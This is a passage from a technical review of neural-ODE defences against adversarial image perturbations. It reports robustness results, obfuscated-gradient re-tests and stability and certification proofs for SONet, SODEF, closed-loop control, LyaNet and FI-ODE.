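SONet appeared to match adversarial training without using any adversarial examples. Huang and colleagues' headline result came from SOBlock, a ten-layer ResNet in which a stabilized block replaces only the first convolution. On CIFAR-10, SOBlock had 91.57% clean accuracy and 62.35% robust accuracy under 20 iterations of PGD, compared with 76.29% and 45.24% for the same ResNet trained with TRADES.

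The table includes the further attacks that Huang and colleagues ran on these networks. All accuracies are percentages, and the ℓ∞ radius is 0.031, or about 8/255. A higher TRADES weight puts more emphasis on robustness.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 iterations | PGD, 1,000 iterations | Carlini–Wagner | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36 | 61.62 | 24.25 | 11.20 | 15.10 |
| SOBlock | 91.57 | 62.35 | 55.43 | 0 | 11.68 |
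| ResNet, TRADES weight 1 | 82.74 | 37.64 | 35.78 | 35.78 | 69.97 |
| ResNet, TRADES weight 6 | 76.29 | 45.24 | 44.70 | 39.77 | 65.97 |

The PGD results alone give reason to doubt that stability made SONet robust. Going from 20 to 1,000 iterations lowered SONet's accuracy by 37 percentage points but lowered that of the TRADES networks by less than two. SOBlock also did better than SONet, although all its layers after the first are ordinary ResNet layers with no limit on their gain. If stability were the source of the robustness, a network with more stabilized blocks should not do so much worse.

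### How the solver misled the attack

Huang and colleagues investigated the numerical solver next. Their main experiments used DOPRI5, an adaptive solver that computes each step at two levels of accuracy and estimates the error from the difference between the results. It accepts the step if the estimated error is within a chosen tolerance and otherwise tries again with a shorter step. The estimate also determines the length of the next step, so an attack that changes the image also changes the step lengths.

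They trained SOBlock again with different solvers, this time in a larger residual network, and trained ordinary neural ODEs (ODENet) for comparison. Euler and RK4, a fourth-order method, took fixed steps of length 1. Bosh3 and adaptive Heun are adaptive solvers of lower order than DOPRI5.

| Network | Solver (tolerance) | Clean | PGD, 20 iterations | PGD, 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOBlock | Euler | 94.41 | 0 | 0 |
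| SOBlock | RK4 | 92.06 | 0 | 0 |
| SOBlock | DOPRI5 (0.1) | 94.22 | 71.20 | 63.20 |
| SOBlock | DOPRI5 (0.01) | 93.98 | 64.66 | 46.40 |
| SOBlock | DOPRI5 (0.001) | 94.32 | 63.87 | 46.20 |
| SOBlock | Bosh3 (0.1) | 92.85 | 66.00 | 52.84 |
| SOBlock | Adaptive Heun (0.1) | 92.42 | 61.16 | 55.84 |
| ODENet | Euler | 87.04 | 0 | 0 |
| ODENet | RK4 | 87.78 | 0 | 0 |
| ODENet | DOPRI5 (0.1) | 87.41 | 42.69 | 13.14 |
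| ODENet | DOPRI5 (0.001) | 87.54 | 36.19 | 7.75 |

With fixed steps, both SOBlock and ODENet lose all their apparent robustness. Huang and colleagues conclude that the adaptive steps disturb the gradients that PGD relies on. They also recorded the solver's steps in an ODENet during an attack. With a tolerance of 0.1, DOPRI5 ended its first step at time 0.262 after one PGD iteration and at 0.244 after 1,000. With a tolerance of 0.001, the shifts were smaller, but by the thousandth iteration the solver was taking an extra step.

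The exact mechanism is less certain. A looser tolerance went with higher robust accuracy for DOPRI5, but not consistently for Bosh3. The networks in the table also differ in more than whether their steps adapt, since each has its own trained weights and a single Euler step of length 1 can approximate the differential equation poorly.

The more important evidence comes from attacks that do not rely on PGD's gradients, because they target the same networks with the adaptive solver still in place. Instead of computing the gradient, SPSA estimates it from the network's outputs at randomly perturbed inputs. With only 20 iterations and 32 samples, it was weak against the TRADES networks, leaving them with at least 66% accuracy, far more than PGD did. Yet it reduced SOBlock's accuracy to 11.68%, whereas 1,000 iterations of PGD had left it at 55.43%. This strongly suggests that SOBlock's gradients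 were obfuscated.

The Carlini–Wagner attack reduced SOBlock's accuracy to 0%, so SOBlock was not robust. Like PGD, the attack uses gradients, but its loss is based on the gap between class scores instead of cross-entropy. Its success suggests that the solver did not make every gradient useless and that PGD failed partly because of its loss.

Despite these results, *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) describes SONet as a provably stable architecture with non-trivial robustness. It also cites a finding that using different solver tolerances in training and testing improves robustness, but this finding would need the same gradient-free checks. *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (2023) instead seeks formal proofs because of the problem with adaptive solvers. It restricts the solver to a discrete set of times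 and step sizes so that a verifier can account for them.

### Why negative eigenvalues do not prove stability

The stability proof has a separate flaw. The Jacobian of the SONet equation at any state is J = D(A − γI), where the diagonal matrix D contains the slopes of the activation function. Huang and colleagues correctly show that all eigenvalues of J have negative real parts, but they then conclude from this that the system is stable and that the length of v never increases.

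That test is valid at an equilibrium, where the Jacobian J is constant. Along a moving trajectory v(t), a small difference d between two states follows dd/dt = J(v(t))d. J now changes with time, so its eigenvalues at each moment do not determine whether d grows.

Markus and Yamabe gave a well-known example, which *An efficient implementation of the Hill-Harmonic Balance method to obtain Floquet exponents* (2017) also uses. It is the linear equation dx/dt = M(t)x with M(t) equal to

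| | |
|---|---|
| −1 + 1.5 cos²t | 1 − 1.5 cos t sin t |
| −1 − 1.5 cos t sin t | −1 + 1.5 sin²t |

The eigenvalues of M(t) are (−1 ± i√7)/4 at every time t, so their real part is −0.25. Yet one solution is e^(t/2)(−cos t, sin t), which grows by a factor of about 148 in ten units of time.

Josić and Rosenbaum explain this geometrically in *Unstable Solutions of Non-Autonomous Linear Differential Equations*. If the matrix stayed fixed at M(0), solutions would spiral in towards zero along a stretched path, moving away from zero on some parts of it. M(t) rotates at just the right speed to keep the growing solution on an outward part. In a frame that rotates with M(t), the equation has a constant matrix with eigenvalues 0.5 and −1, and the positive eigenvalue makes it unstable.

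Josić and Rosenbaum also give a valid test. If xᵀM(t)x ≤ 0 for every x and t, no solution can increase in length. Applied to J, this is the condition for a non-expansive flow, and SONet does not satisfy it. One counterexample has one neuron each in x and z, with W = 1 and γ = 0.1, at a state where their slopes are 1 and 0.1. The eigenvalues of J have real part −0.055, but the distance to a nearby trajectory can momentarily grow at a rate of about 0.40.

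The claim that the length of v never increases is also false. The sigmoid function is strictly increasing and equals ½ at zero, so a SONet state that starts at zero immediately moves away from it. Even if the claim were true, it would limit only the size of each state, not the distance between two states.

*RNNs of RNNs* (Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine, 2021) finds the same eigenvalue criterion in several other machine learning papers, including Haber and Ruthotto's, and calls it "generally false". The criterion can also fail when the equation's right-hand side does not depend explicitly on time. *Some open problems in low dimensional dynamical systems* (2020) discusses a counterexample to Markus and Yamabe's 1960 conjecture. In this system the Jacobian's eigenvalues all equal −1 at every state, yet one trajectory escapes to infinity.

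### A proof that works, and what it implies

For many activation functions, a Lyapunov function does prove that SONet is stable. Let s be a strictly increasing activation function with s(0) = 0, such as tanh, and leave out the biases. Write B = A − γI and let u = Bv be the vector of inputs to the activation functions. Since dv/dt = s(u), it follows that du/dt = Bs(u). Now define

V(u) = Σ ∫ s(r) dr, with each integral running from 0 to uᵢ

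V is zero at u = 0 and positive everywhere else, because s(r) has the same sign as r. Along a trajectory its rate of change is

dV/dt = s(u)ᵀBs(u) = s(u)ᵀAs(u) − γ‖s(u)‖² = −γ‖s(u)‖²

The term with A vanishes because A is skew-symmetric, so V decreases whenever u is nonzero. Every trajectory stays bounded because V grows without limit as u does. Since γ is positive, B is invertible, and u = 0 only when v = 0. Every trajectory therefore converges to v = 0.

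*On annular short-time stability conditions for generalized Persidskii systems* (2022) uses Lyapunov functions of this kind, with an added quadratic term, for a wider class of systems. *Unifying matrix stability concepts with a view to applications* (2019) also notes that stable Jacobians do not guarantee global stability, but that diagonal stability, a stronger condition on matrices, does for some families of nonlinear systems. B is diagonally stable because its symmetric part is −γI.

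The new proof establishes most of the theorem for these activation functions. For each input, some ε works for all running times, though it may differ between inputs. But this is because every image ends up at the same state. For tanh, small differences eventually shrink in proportion to e^(−γt). With γ = 0.1, such a difference falls by a factor of 1,000 in about 69 units of time, even if it separates two classes. A fixed bias doesn't change this, since it only moves the common equilibrium away from zero. Making the bias depend on the image would preserve some information, but a change in the bias could then move the equilibrium by up to 1/γ times that change, or ten times for γ = 0.1.

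Huang and colleagues avoided this loss of information because they ran the equation for only one unit of time and set γ to zero. But over one unit of time, Grönwall's inequality guarantees the ε–δ condition for every neural ODE whose right-hand side has a finite gain, so the theorem gives SONet no advantage. With γ = 0, V stays constant and the theorem's conclusion can fail over long times. In the two-neuron example with tanh, the state then circles the origin forever, taking about 6.3 units of time to complete a small orbit and about 43 to complete one that reaches 10 on each axis. Because larger orbits take longer, two trajectories that start close together on orbits of slightly different size gradually separate until they are on opposite sides of the origin.

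SODEF, a later defence, tries to place the features of each class near a separate stable equilibrium instead of sending every image to the same one.

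## SODEF: placing features near stable equilibria, and the later re-test

A network that sends every image to the same equilibrium eventually loses the information that distinguishes the classes. *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) introduced SODEF, a network designed to give each class its own stable equilibria, far from those of other classes. The features of a slightly altered image should then start near the right equilibrium and move toward it.

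SODEF has three parts. A feature extractor, usually an existing image classifier without its last layer, turns the image into a vector z(0). A neural ODE with a small two-layer right-hand side f then evolves z(0) into z(T), with T = 5 in most experiments. The final layer has one unit vector per class, and each class's score is the inner product of its vector with z(T).

Kang and colleagues fix these class vectors before training and spread them as far apart as possible. If a is the largest cosine between any two of k unit vectors, the squared length of their sum is at most k + k(k − 1)a. A squared length cannot be negative, so a is at least −1/(k − 1), and some arrangement reaches this limit. For ten classes, the vectors are about 96 degrees apart.

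### From three constraints to local stability

Let J be the Jacobian of f at z(0). Training is supposed to satisfy three constraints, where E is the average over images and i is any coordinate:

E‖f(z(0))‖ < ε

E[Jᵢᵢ] < 0

E[|Jᵢᵢ| − Σ|Jᵢⱼ|] > 0, with the sum over all j other than i

The first constraint keeps the velocity at z(0) close to zero, so that z(0) is nearly an equilibrium. The other two make each diagonal entry of J negative and larger in magnitude than the rest of its row combined. Finding the eigenvalues of a large matrix during training would take a lot of computation, but checking these conditions requires only its entries.

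The Levy–Desplanques theorem connects a matrix's entries to its eigenvalues. Every eigenvalue lies in a disc around one of the diagonal entries, whose radius is the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. If the diagonal is negative and dominant, all these discs lie to the left of zero. For example, the discs for the matrix with rows (−2, 1) and (0.5, −1) extend no further right than −0.5, and its eigenvalues are about −2.37 and −0.63.

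The Hartman–Grobman theorem extends the result to the nonlinear equation. If no eigenvalue at an equilibrium has real part zero, a continuous change of coordinates turns the nearby trajectories into those of the linear equation dz/dt = Jz. So if all the real parts are negative, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. Unlike SONet's proof, this argument uses the eigenvalue test only at an equilibrium, where it is valid.

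### Between the theorems and a defence

The constraints hold only on average across images. If Jᵢᵢ is −3 for half of the images and +1 for the other half, its average is −1, but small differences near images in the second half can grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, by T = 5. The training loss is even looser because it sums over the coordinates before applying a penalty. A diagonal Jacobian with entries −10 and +1 incurs almost no penalty, even though differences along the second coordinate grow. Training may still produce a more stable network than the loss requires. Kang and colleagues plotted the eigenvalues of J for a trained SODEF and found them all on the negative side, whereas an ordinary neural ODE had many positive ones.

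A low velocity does not guarantee a nearby equilibrium either. In one dimension, for example, if the velocity is 0.01 and the slope is −0.001, a straight-line extrapolation puts the equilibrium 10 units away. Kang and colleagues also prove that training cannot make every feature a stable equilibrium if the features fill an open region, because f and its Jacobian would then be zero throughout that region. They settle for finitely many stable equilibria with low velocities elsewhere.

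Kang and colleagues' proof that such an f exists also shows that their constraints are weak. On the features of each class, the proof uses f(z) = −β(z − z*), where z* is one chosen feature and β can be as small as necessary. With β = 0.05, a difference between two states shrinks by only 22% by T = 5. In 100 dimensions, both Jacobian penalties would already be below 1% of their value at β = 0, so faster contraction would barely reduce the loss. Kang and colleagues rightly object that f = 0 satisfies the constraint of TisODE, the earlier defence by Yan and colleagues, without providing any stability, but their own constraints allow an f that provides hardly any.

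The size of the neighbourhood is also unknown, because the Hartman–Grobman theorem establishes only that one exists. Kang and colleagues concede that an exact bound on the perturbation is hard to obtain. If the perturbation pushes a feature outside the basin, stability can help the attacker, since the flow may carry the feature to an equilibrium of another class.

All of this concerns changes to z(0), but an attacker changes pixels. If the extractor has a gain of 20, a pixel change with an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 can move the feature by 10 before the ODE starts. Kang and colleagues also attacked the features directly, with a one-step attack of size 0.5 on z(0). Accuracy under this attack was 59.9% for SODEF, 18.5% for an ordinary neural ODE, and 0% for a network without an ODE. The ODE seems to dampen changes to the features, at least under this weak attack, but it cannot limit how much the extractor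 amplifies a pixel change.

### The original results

In the most important experiment, Kang and colleagues attached SODEF to a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES. They froze the TRADES network, replaced its last layer and trained only the new part. The table gives accuracy in percent under AutoAttack and its four component attacks, with perturbation radii of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. APGD is the version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, and DLR is a loss based on the gap between class scores.

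| Attack | TRADES, ℓ∞ | With SODEF, ℓ∞ | TRADES, ℓ2 | With SODEF, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.48 | 85.18 | 85.48 | 85.18 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 56.08 | 70.90 | 61.74 | 74.35 |
| APGD, DLR | 53.70 | 64.15 | 59.22 | 68.55 |
| FAB (nearest class change) | 54.18 | 82.92 | 60.31 | 83.15 |
| Square (random search) | 59.12 | 62.21 | 72.65 | 76.02 |
| AutoAttack | 53.69 | 57.76 | 59.42 | 67.75 |

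SODEF raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 4 points in the ℓ∞ norm and 8 in the ℓ2 norm, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. But in the ℓ∞ tests, Square, which uses no gradients, went from being the weakest of the four attacks against the plain TRADES network to the strongest against SODEF. This suggests obfuscated gradients.

Kang and colleagues also trained SODEF without adversarial examples. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, it kept 55.6% accuracy, compared with 3.2% for an ordinary neural ODE and 3.8% for TisODE. The attack took 20 steps of size 0.1, equal to its full ℓ∞ radius, which is very coarse. SODEF's accuracy fell to 34% on images made by attacking an ordinary ResNet-18. An attack made for another network should not work better than one with full access to SODEF, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that obfuscated gradients may explain why this one did.

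They argue against this explanation with a simplified SODEF whose ODE is linear, dz/dt = −CCᵀz. The direct attack on this model was stronger than the transferred ones, leaving 29.2% accuracy compared with 43.9% and 51.3%. However, this ODE and the final layer are together equivalent to a single linear layer, which has little scope for hiding gradients. If C is invertible, the ODE also has only one equilibrium, at zero, so it lacks the separate equilibria that SODEF is meant to have. Much of the model's accuracy under attack may come from the fixed class vectors. A network with those vectors and no ODE kept 20.5% accuracy under its own direct attack, compared with 2.6% for one with an ordinary last layer.

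The choice of solver, which was decisive for SONet, made little difference to SODEF. Its accuracy under the one-step attack was between 68% and 71% with all five solvers, including Euler's method with fixed steps. The comparison did not include a stronger attack.

The running time mattered far more. These are the accuracies in percent under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, again without adversarial training:

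| T | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.10 | 3.34 | 4.52 | 24.22 | 80.16 | 82.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.00 | 4.87 | 4.33 | 30.66 | 78.80 | 79.10 |

Kang and colleagues read the rise as evidence for their theory, because a larger T gives a perturbation more time to die out. If so, the result would be remarkable, since at T = 10 a network trained without adversarial examples scores 15 points higher under attack on CIFAR-10 than the TRADES network with SODEF. But the gradients may have become too small for the attack to use, as on the cubic equation at T = 10. Accuracy under attack is consistent with both explanations, so telling them apart requires a test that does not rely on these gradients.

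### The re-test

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal et al., 2022) re-tested SODEF along with eight other defences that run an iterative computation for each input. The re-test used the published code and weights for SODEF on top of TRADES.

The original evaluation included a transfer test, in which AutoAttack attacked the static TRADES network and SODEF then classified the resulting images. This test was weak because AutoAttack returns the original image unchanged if it fails to fool the network or if the network already misclassifies the image. TRADES is about 85% accurate on clean images and 54% accurate under attack, so AutoAttack found a successful perturbation for only about 31% of the images, and SODEF received the other 69% or so unperturbed. Even the successful perturbations were not ideal for transfer, because AutoAttack doesn't increase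 the network's confidence in a wrong answer once it has found one. Such an image may lie just beyond the decision boundary of TRADES but still on the correct side of SODEF's.

Croce and colleagues instead ran APGD for 100 iterations on every image with three different losses, and kept the image with the highest loss whether or not it fooled TRADES. They counted SODEF as fooled if any of the resulting images changed its answer to a wrong one. The table gives accuracy in percent on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images:

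| Norm and radius | TRADES alone, AutoAttack | SODEF, transferred AutoAttack | SODEF, transferred APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 53.9 | 60.9 | 52.2 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 59.1 | 66.8 | 58.2 |

With the better transfer attack, SODEF's advantage disappears in both norms. The remaining differences are 17 and 9 images, which is weak evidence that SODEF does harm. But the attack did not use SODEF's own gradients, and a direct attack that handles the ODE might lower these accuracies further.

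A larger network gave the same result. Its extractor alone had a robust accuracy of 66.56%, and Kang and colleagues had reported 71.28% with SODEF. Transferred APGD reduced the SODEF figure to 65.02%, and it fell to 64.20% when only images classified correctly under both transferred APGD and AutoAttack counted as robust.

The transfer may have worked so well because the extractor is unprotected. SODEF and the static network share it, so an image that moves the features far into the region of a wrong class for TRADES gives SODEF the same displaced features. A stable ODE can then settle on the wrong answer. But Croce and colleagues did not measure where the features went, and they did not re-test the networks trained without adversarial examples, including those with T = 10.

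### Closed-loop control of activations

SODEF's weights are fixed after training, and its ODE has to correct every perturbation through its own dynamics. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2021) adds a feedback controller that observes each layer's activations and adjusts them while the network is running.

A controller needs a target, but the correct activations for an altered image are unknown. Chen and colleagues assume that the activations of clean images lie near a low-dimensional surface in each layer. They estimate this surface from clean training images, either with principal component analysis, which gives a flat subspace, or with a small autoencoder. For each new image, they then look for controls uₜ, vectors added to the activations, that bring the activations xₜ closer to the surface without becoming too large. If 𝓔ₜ is the map onto the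 surface and R sets the price of control, the cost is

Σ ( ‖𝓔ₜ(xₜ) − xₜ‖² + uₜᵀRuₜ )

The algorithm starts with all controls at zero. It runs the image through the network, passes the derivatives of the cost back through the layers, adjusts the controls and repeats. The cost contains no class label because the label is unknown when the network is in use.

Chen and colleagues prove an error bound for linear networks. In the simplest case all layers are orthogonal. Split the input perturbation into a part p within the subspace of clean images and a part q perpendicular to it. With c as the price of control and α = c/(1 + c), the squared error after t layers is

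α²ᵗ‖q‖² + ‖p‖²

For c = 1, five layers shrink the perpendicular part of a perturbation by a factor of 32 but do not shrink the part within the subspace. Chen and colleagues expect adversarial perturbations to be mostly perpendicular, and this may be true of attacks on the original network. But an attacker who knows about the controller can choose a perturbation within the subspace, where the theorem does not guarantee protection.

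The experiments used attacks on the original network. On a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, control raised accuracy under PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 from 0% to 50%, while clean accuracy fell from 92% to 88% or 89%. At 8/255, accuracy under PGD was at most 11%. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, it was between 75% and 79% at all three radii tested. Accuracy should fall as the allowed perturbation grows, so this attack probably did not use the larger perturbations it was allowed.

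According to Croce and colleagues, Chen and colleagues considered an attack on the complete defence infeasible because the attacker would have to steer the controls towards zero and differentiate through the whole optimization. Neither is necessary, because the controlled network can make mistakes with nonzero controls and an approximate gradient may be good enough. Croce and colleagues let the defence compute its controls, then treated them as constants and differentiated only the final pass through the network.

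They had to train their own network and search for some undocumented settings. Their version had 89.1% clean accuracy and 34.5% accuracy under PGD aimed at the original network at 2/255, below the 50% Chen and colleagues reported. Accuracy fell to 9.5% under PGD with the approximate gradient and to 5.6% under APGD. The original defence might have done somewhat better than this reproduction, but most of the robustness they reproduced depended on computing the attack without the controller. The controlled network also took 59 times as long to classify an image.

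*Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control* (2022), a later version of the idea, again solves an optimal control problem for each input. It treats the extra delay and the theoretical guarantees as central questions.

### Stable neural ODEs since the re-test

Luo, Zou and Huang (2025) argue in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* that SODEF's goal of making each clean training feature an equilibrium is stricter than necessary. A perturbed feature needs only to stay in the basin of attraction of the correct class, not return to the feature of one particular image. Their network, Zubov-Net, learns a Lyapunov function for each class and uses these functions as the classifier, so that the decision regions are also meant to be the basins of attraction.

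They also derive a certified radius, (1 − W)/(L₁L₂), where W (between 0 and 1) is the value of the correct class's Lyapunov function at z(0), L₁ is the gain of the feature extractor and L₂ is the gain of the Lyapunov function. Unlike SODEF's analysis, this formula accounts for the extractor. But it requires the learned functions to match the true dynamics exactly over whole regions, and training checks the match only at selected states.

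Luo and colleagues retrained SODEF with a ResNet-18 extractor and no adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under ten-step PGD was 57.4% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and 57.2% at 16/255. These figures are weak evidence about SODEF's robustness, because the undefended ResNet-18 kept 52.5% and 52.0% under the same attack. PGD was evidently not working properly, since doubling the radius had almost no effect and the one-step attack did more damage than PGD to both networks.

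Under AutoAttack at 16/255, Zubov-Net kept only 6.84% accuracy, compared with 59.4% under PGD at the same radius. Two other stable neural ODEs kept 3.31% and 4.32%, and three adversarially trained networks kept between 12% and 25%. Combining Zubov-Net with TRADES gave 25.81%, less than a percentage point above the best of those three. For the transfer test, Luo and colleagues generated images with an ordinary ResNet-18 and neural ODE. Transferring high-loss images from the static TRADES network, as in the test that removed SODEF's advantage, would be a more demanding test of Zubov-Net combined with TRADES.

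*Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* (Harting, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) addresses the unknown size of the neighbourhood by constructing neural ODEs with a stable equilibrium at the origin and an exactly known basin, the set of states where a learned Lyapunov function is below 1. The paper tests the method on nonlinear systems whose basins have complicated shapes. An image classifier would need such a basin for every class and a bound on how far the extractor can move a feature.

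## Checking a Lyapunov condition over a whole region: LyaNet, FI-ODE and neural controllers

An exactly known basin is one way to guarantee that a neural ODE reaches the right answer. Another is to find a measure of error that falls along every trajectory, wherever the trajectory ends. *LyaNet* (Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue, 2022) uses the training loss, which already measures error, as the Lyapunov function. Unlike SODEF, it does not try to place equilibria at particular features.

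In LyaNet the image x acts as a constant drive. The state η starts at zero for every image and follows dη/dt = f(η, x, t) from time 0 to time 1, and a final layer turns it into class scores. Let V(η) be the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that these scores give to the correct class. Training penalizes the quantity

max{0, ⟨∇V(η), f(η, x, t)⟩ + κV(η)}

The inner product is the rate at which the loss changes, so the penalty is zero wherever the loss falls at a rate of at least κ times its current value. If this holds along a whole trajectory, the loss at time t is at most e^(−κt) times the initial loss. With ten classes and equal initial scores, the loss starts at ln 10, or about 2.30. The classification is correct whenever the loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69, because the correct class then has a probability above one half. If the condition holds with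 κ = 1.21, the loss is below ln 2 by time 1.

### From falling loss to robustness

Suppose that an attacker changes each pixel by at most ε, and that this changes the rate of V by at most Lε. V then falls at a rate of at least κV − Lε, and the proof in the appendix of *LyaNet* (2022) solves this inequality to get

V(1) ≤ e^(−κ)V(0) + (Lε/κ)(1 − e^(−κ))

The prediction is safe if the right side is below ln 2. This bound has the same form as the bound for a contracting system whose drive has changed.

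The bound is useful only if L is small. For κ = 3, a first term of 0.1 and a radius of 8/255, L can be at most about 60. On CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 numbers per image, dynamics with a gain of just 1.1 in the ℓ2 norm can have an L that large. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues use a ResNet-18 to set the dynamics and do not limit its gain. Raising κ does not necessarily help, because speeding up the dynamics by some factor multiplies both κ and L by that factor.

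The theorem also requires the loss to fall at the states that the perturbed trajectory visits, which the original trajectory may never reach. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues define their loss as an integral along the network's own trajectories. Even if that integral is zero, V may rise just beside those trajectories. TisODE has the same limitation.

Their main training algorithm partly avoids this problem. It draws random states from a cube or a ball and random times between 0 and 1, then penalizes violations at those points without solving the differential equation. For networks with hundreds of thousands of state variables, a second algorithm follows the trajectories and compares V at successive times.

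### LyaNet under attack

The table gives accuracy in percent under PGD, converted from the error rates that Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues report. The first LyaNet row shows results for the algorithm that uses randomly drawn states. The last row shows results for the trajectory-based algorithm on a continuous-in-depth network, a larger neural ODE modelled on a ResNet.

| Network | Fashion MNIST, clean | Fashion MNIST, ℓ∞ 8/255 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 127/255 |
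|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91.83 | 15.45 | 80.27 | 23.56 | 59.94 |
| Neural ODE | 91.34 | 22.10 | 81.50 | 24.30 | 61.09 |
| LyaNet | 92.10 | 53.67 | 82.78 | 41.03 | 61.75 |
| Continuous-in-depth | 92.33 | 8.15 | 86.88 | 11.21 | 58.47 |
| Continuous-in-depth, LyaNet | 92.82 | 6.04 | 87.01 | 8.97 | 60.18 |

LyaNet roughly keeps its clean accuracy and gains 17 to 32 points over the neural ODE in the ℓ∞ norm, but less than one point in the ℓ2 norm on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it has 8.92% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, compared with 7.23% for the neural ODE. (That figure and LyaNet's clean accuracy are identical to those of ResNet-18 in the same table, so they may be a copying error.)

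The attack was probably weak, because an undefended ResNet-18 should not keep 24% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. In the SONet experiments, ordinary neural ODEs with fixed steps fell to 0% at about the same radius. PGD is also the only attack in the comparison, so obfuscated gradients could explain LyaNet's advantage.

The trajectory-based version showed no gain in robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that its time steps were too coarse. Another possible reason is that it never trains on the states off the trajectory that an attack reaches.

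### Why a small sampled loss is not a proof

Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues found that 500 random states were enough to estimate their loss reliably in a 100-dimensional state space. That is plausible for an average, but a guarantee depends on the worst state. Suppose V rises only inside a cube half as wide as the sampled cube. In ten dimensions, the smaller cube fills about a thousandth of the volume, and 500 random samples all miss it about 61% of the time. In 100 dimensions, it fills less than one part in 10³⁰, so random sampling has almost no chance of finding it.

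The theorem also assumes that the loss is exactly zero, and Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues leave the case of a small positive loss to future work. Since V depends on the image and its label, a condition that holds for every training image may fail for a new one, so a certificate has to check each test image separately, at every relevant state.

### A boundary that trajectories cannot cross

*FI-ODE* (Yujia Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) reduces the number of states that need checking. It requires only that a chosen set of acceptable states be forward invariant, not that V fall everywhere. A trajectory can leave the set only by crossing its boundary, so it is enough to check the boundary.

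For a classifier, the state η is a vector of class probabilities. Every image starts at the centre, where all classes are equally likely. The acceptable states for class y are those where y has the highest probability, and the Lyapunov function is

V(η) = 1 − (η_y − max η_i), with the maximum over all i other than y

V is 0 when class y has probability 1, and 1 on the decision boundary, where y ties with the most probable other class. The trajectory starts on this boundary, so if V for the correct class decreases everywhere on it, the trajectory immediately enters the correct set and never leaves.

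The state must remain a vector of probabilities, so at each moment a small optimization problem replaces the network's velocity with the closest one whose entries sum to zero and that does not push any probability below zero.

To allow for an attack, Yujia Huang and colleagues require V to fall with some speed to spare. Let ε be the largest perturbation of the image, L_V the gain of V, and L_f the gain from the image to the velocity f. The condition is

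⟨∇V(η), f(η, x)⟩ ≤ −ε L_V L_f at every η on the boundary

A perturbation of size ε changes f by at most εL_f, which shifts the rate of change of V by at most εL_V L_f. Without the perturbation, that rate is at most −εL_V L_f, so the perturbation cannot make it positive.

L_V is √2, and orthogonal layers keep L_f at 1. Certifying an ℓ2 radius of 0.141 therefore requires V to fall at a rate of at least 0.2 on the whole boundary. As with the margin certificate, scaling everything up leaves the certified radius unchanged.

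### Covering the whole boundary

The boundary contains infinitely many states, so Yujia Huang and colleagues check a finite grid of them and bound how much the rate of V can change between grid points. The grid consists of the boundary states whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/N. They prove that, for suitable N, every boundary state is within 1/N of some grid state in every coordinate. The gains then imply that, for ten classes, the rate of V differs between the two states by at most about 4.5/N, as long as the same rival is in second place in both. With N = 40, a grid state must therefore pass the test by a margin of about 0.11.

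The number of grid states rises quickly with the number of classes. For three classes, the boundary consists of two line segments, and doubling N roughly doubles the number of states. For ten classes, the boundary has eight dimensions, so doubling N multiplies the number of states by roughly 256. The check must also be repeated for each image, because f depends on x.

Training concentrates on the same states. Yujia Huang and colleagues first apply LyaNet's loss to states drawn from the whole set of probability vectors, then switch to states within the correct set. They also limit the gain, which LyaNet does not do.

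### Certified accuracy on images

The table compares FI-ODE with certificates for equilibrium networks (MonDeq) and with versions of FI-ODE that lack one component. Radii are measured in the ℓ2 norm, and accuracies are percentages.

| Data set and radius | Network | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Lipschitz-MonDeq | 95.60 | 94.42 | 83.09 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Semi-MonDeq (100 images) | 99 | 99 | 99 |
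| MNIST, 0.1 | FI-ODE | 99.35 | 99.09 | 95.75 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | Lipschitz-MonDeq | 95.60 | 93.09 | 50.56 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | FI-ODE | 99.35 | 98.83 | 81.65 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | Lipschitz-MonDeq | 66.66 | 50.51 | below 7.37 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | Neural ODE without Lyapunov training | 69.05 | 56.94 | 16.81 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | LyaNet with a gain limit | 73.15 | 64.87 | 41.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | LyaNet with FI-ODE's sampling | 82.83 | 74.81 | 0 |
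| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | FI-ODE | 78.34 | 67.45 | 42.27 |

FI-ODE has the best certified accuracy in the table on CIFAR-10 and, at the larger radius, on MNIST. On MNIST at radius 0.1, Semi-MonDeq scores higher, but its certificate takes so much computation that the test covered only 100 images.

On CIFAR-10, the gain limit matters most. Without it, the network's certified accuracy is zero, even though its accuracy under attack is the highest, at 74.8%. Lyapunov training also contributes a great deal. The new sampling method adds about five points of clean accuracy but less than one point of certified accuracy.

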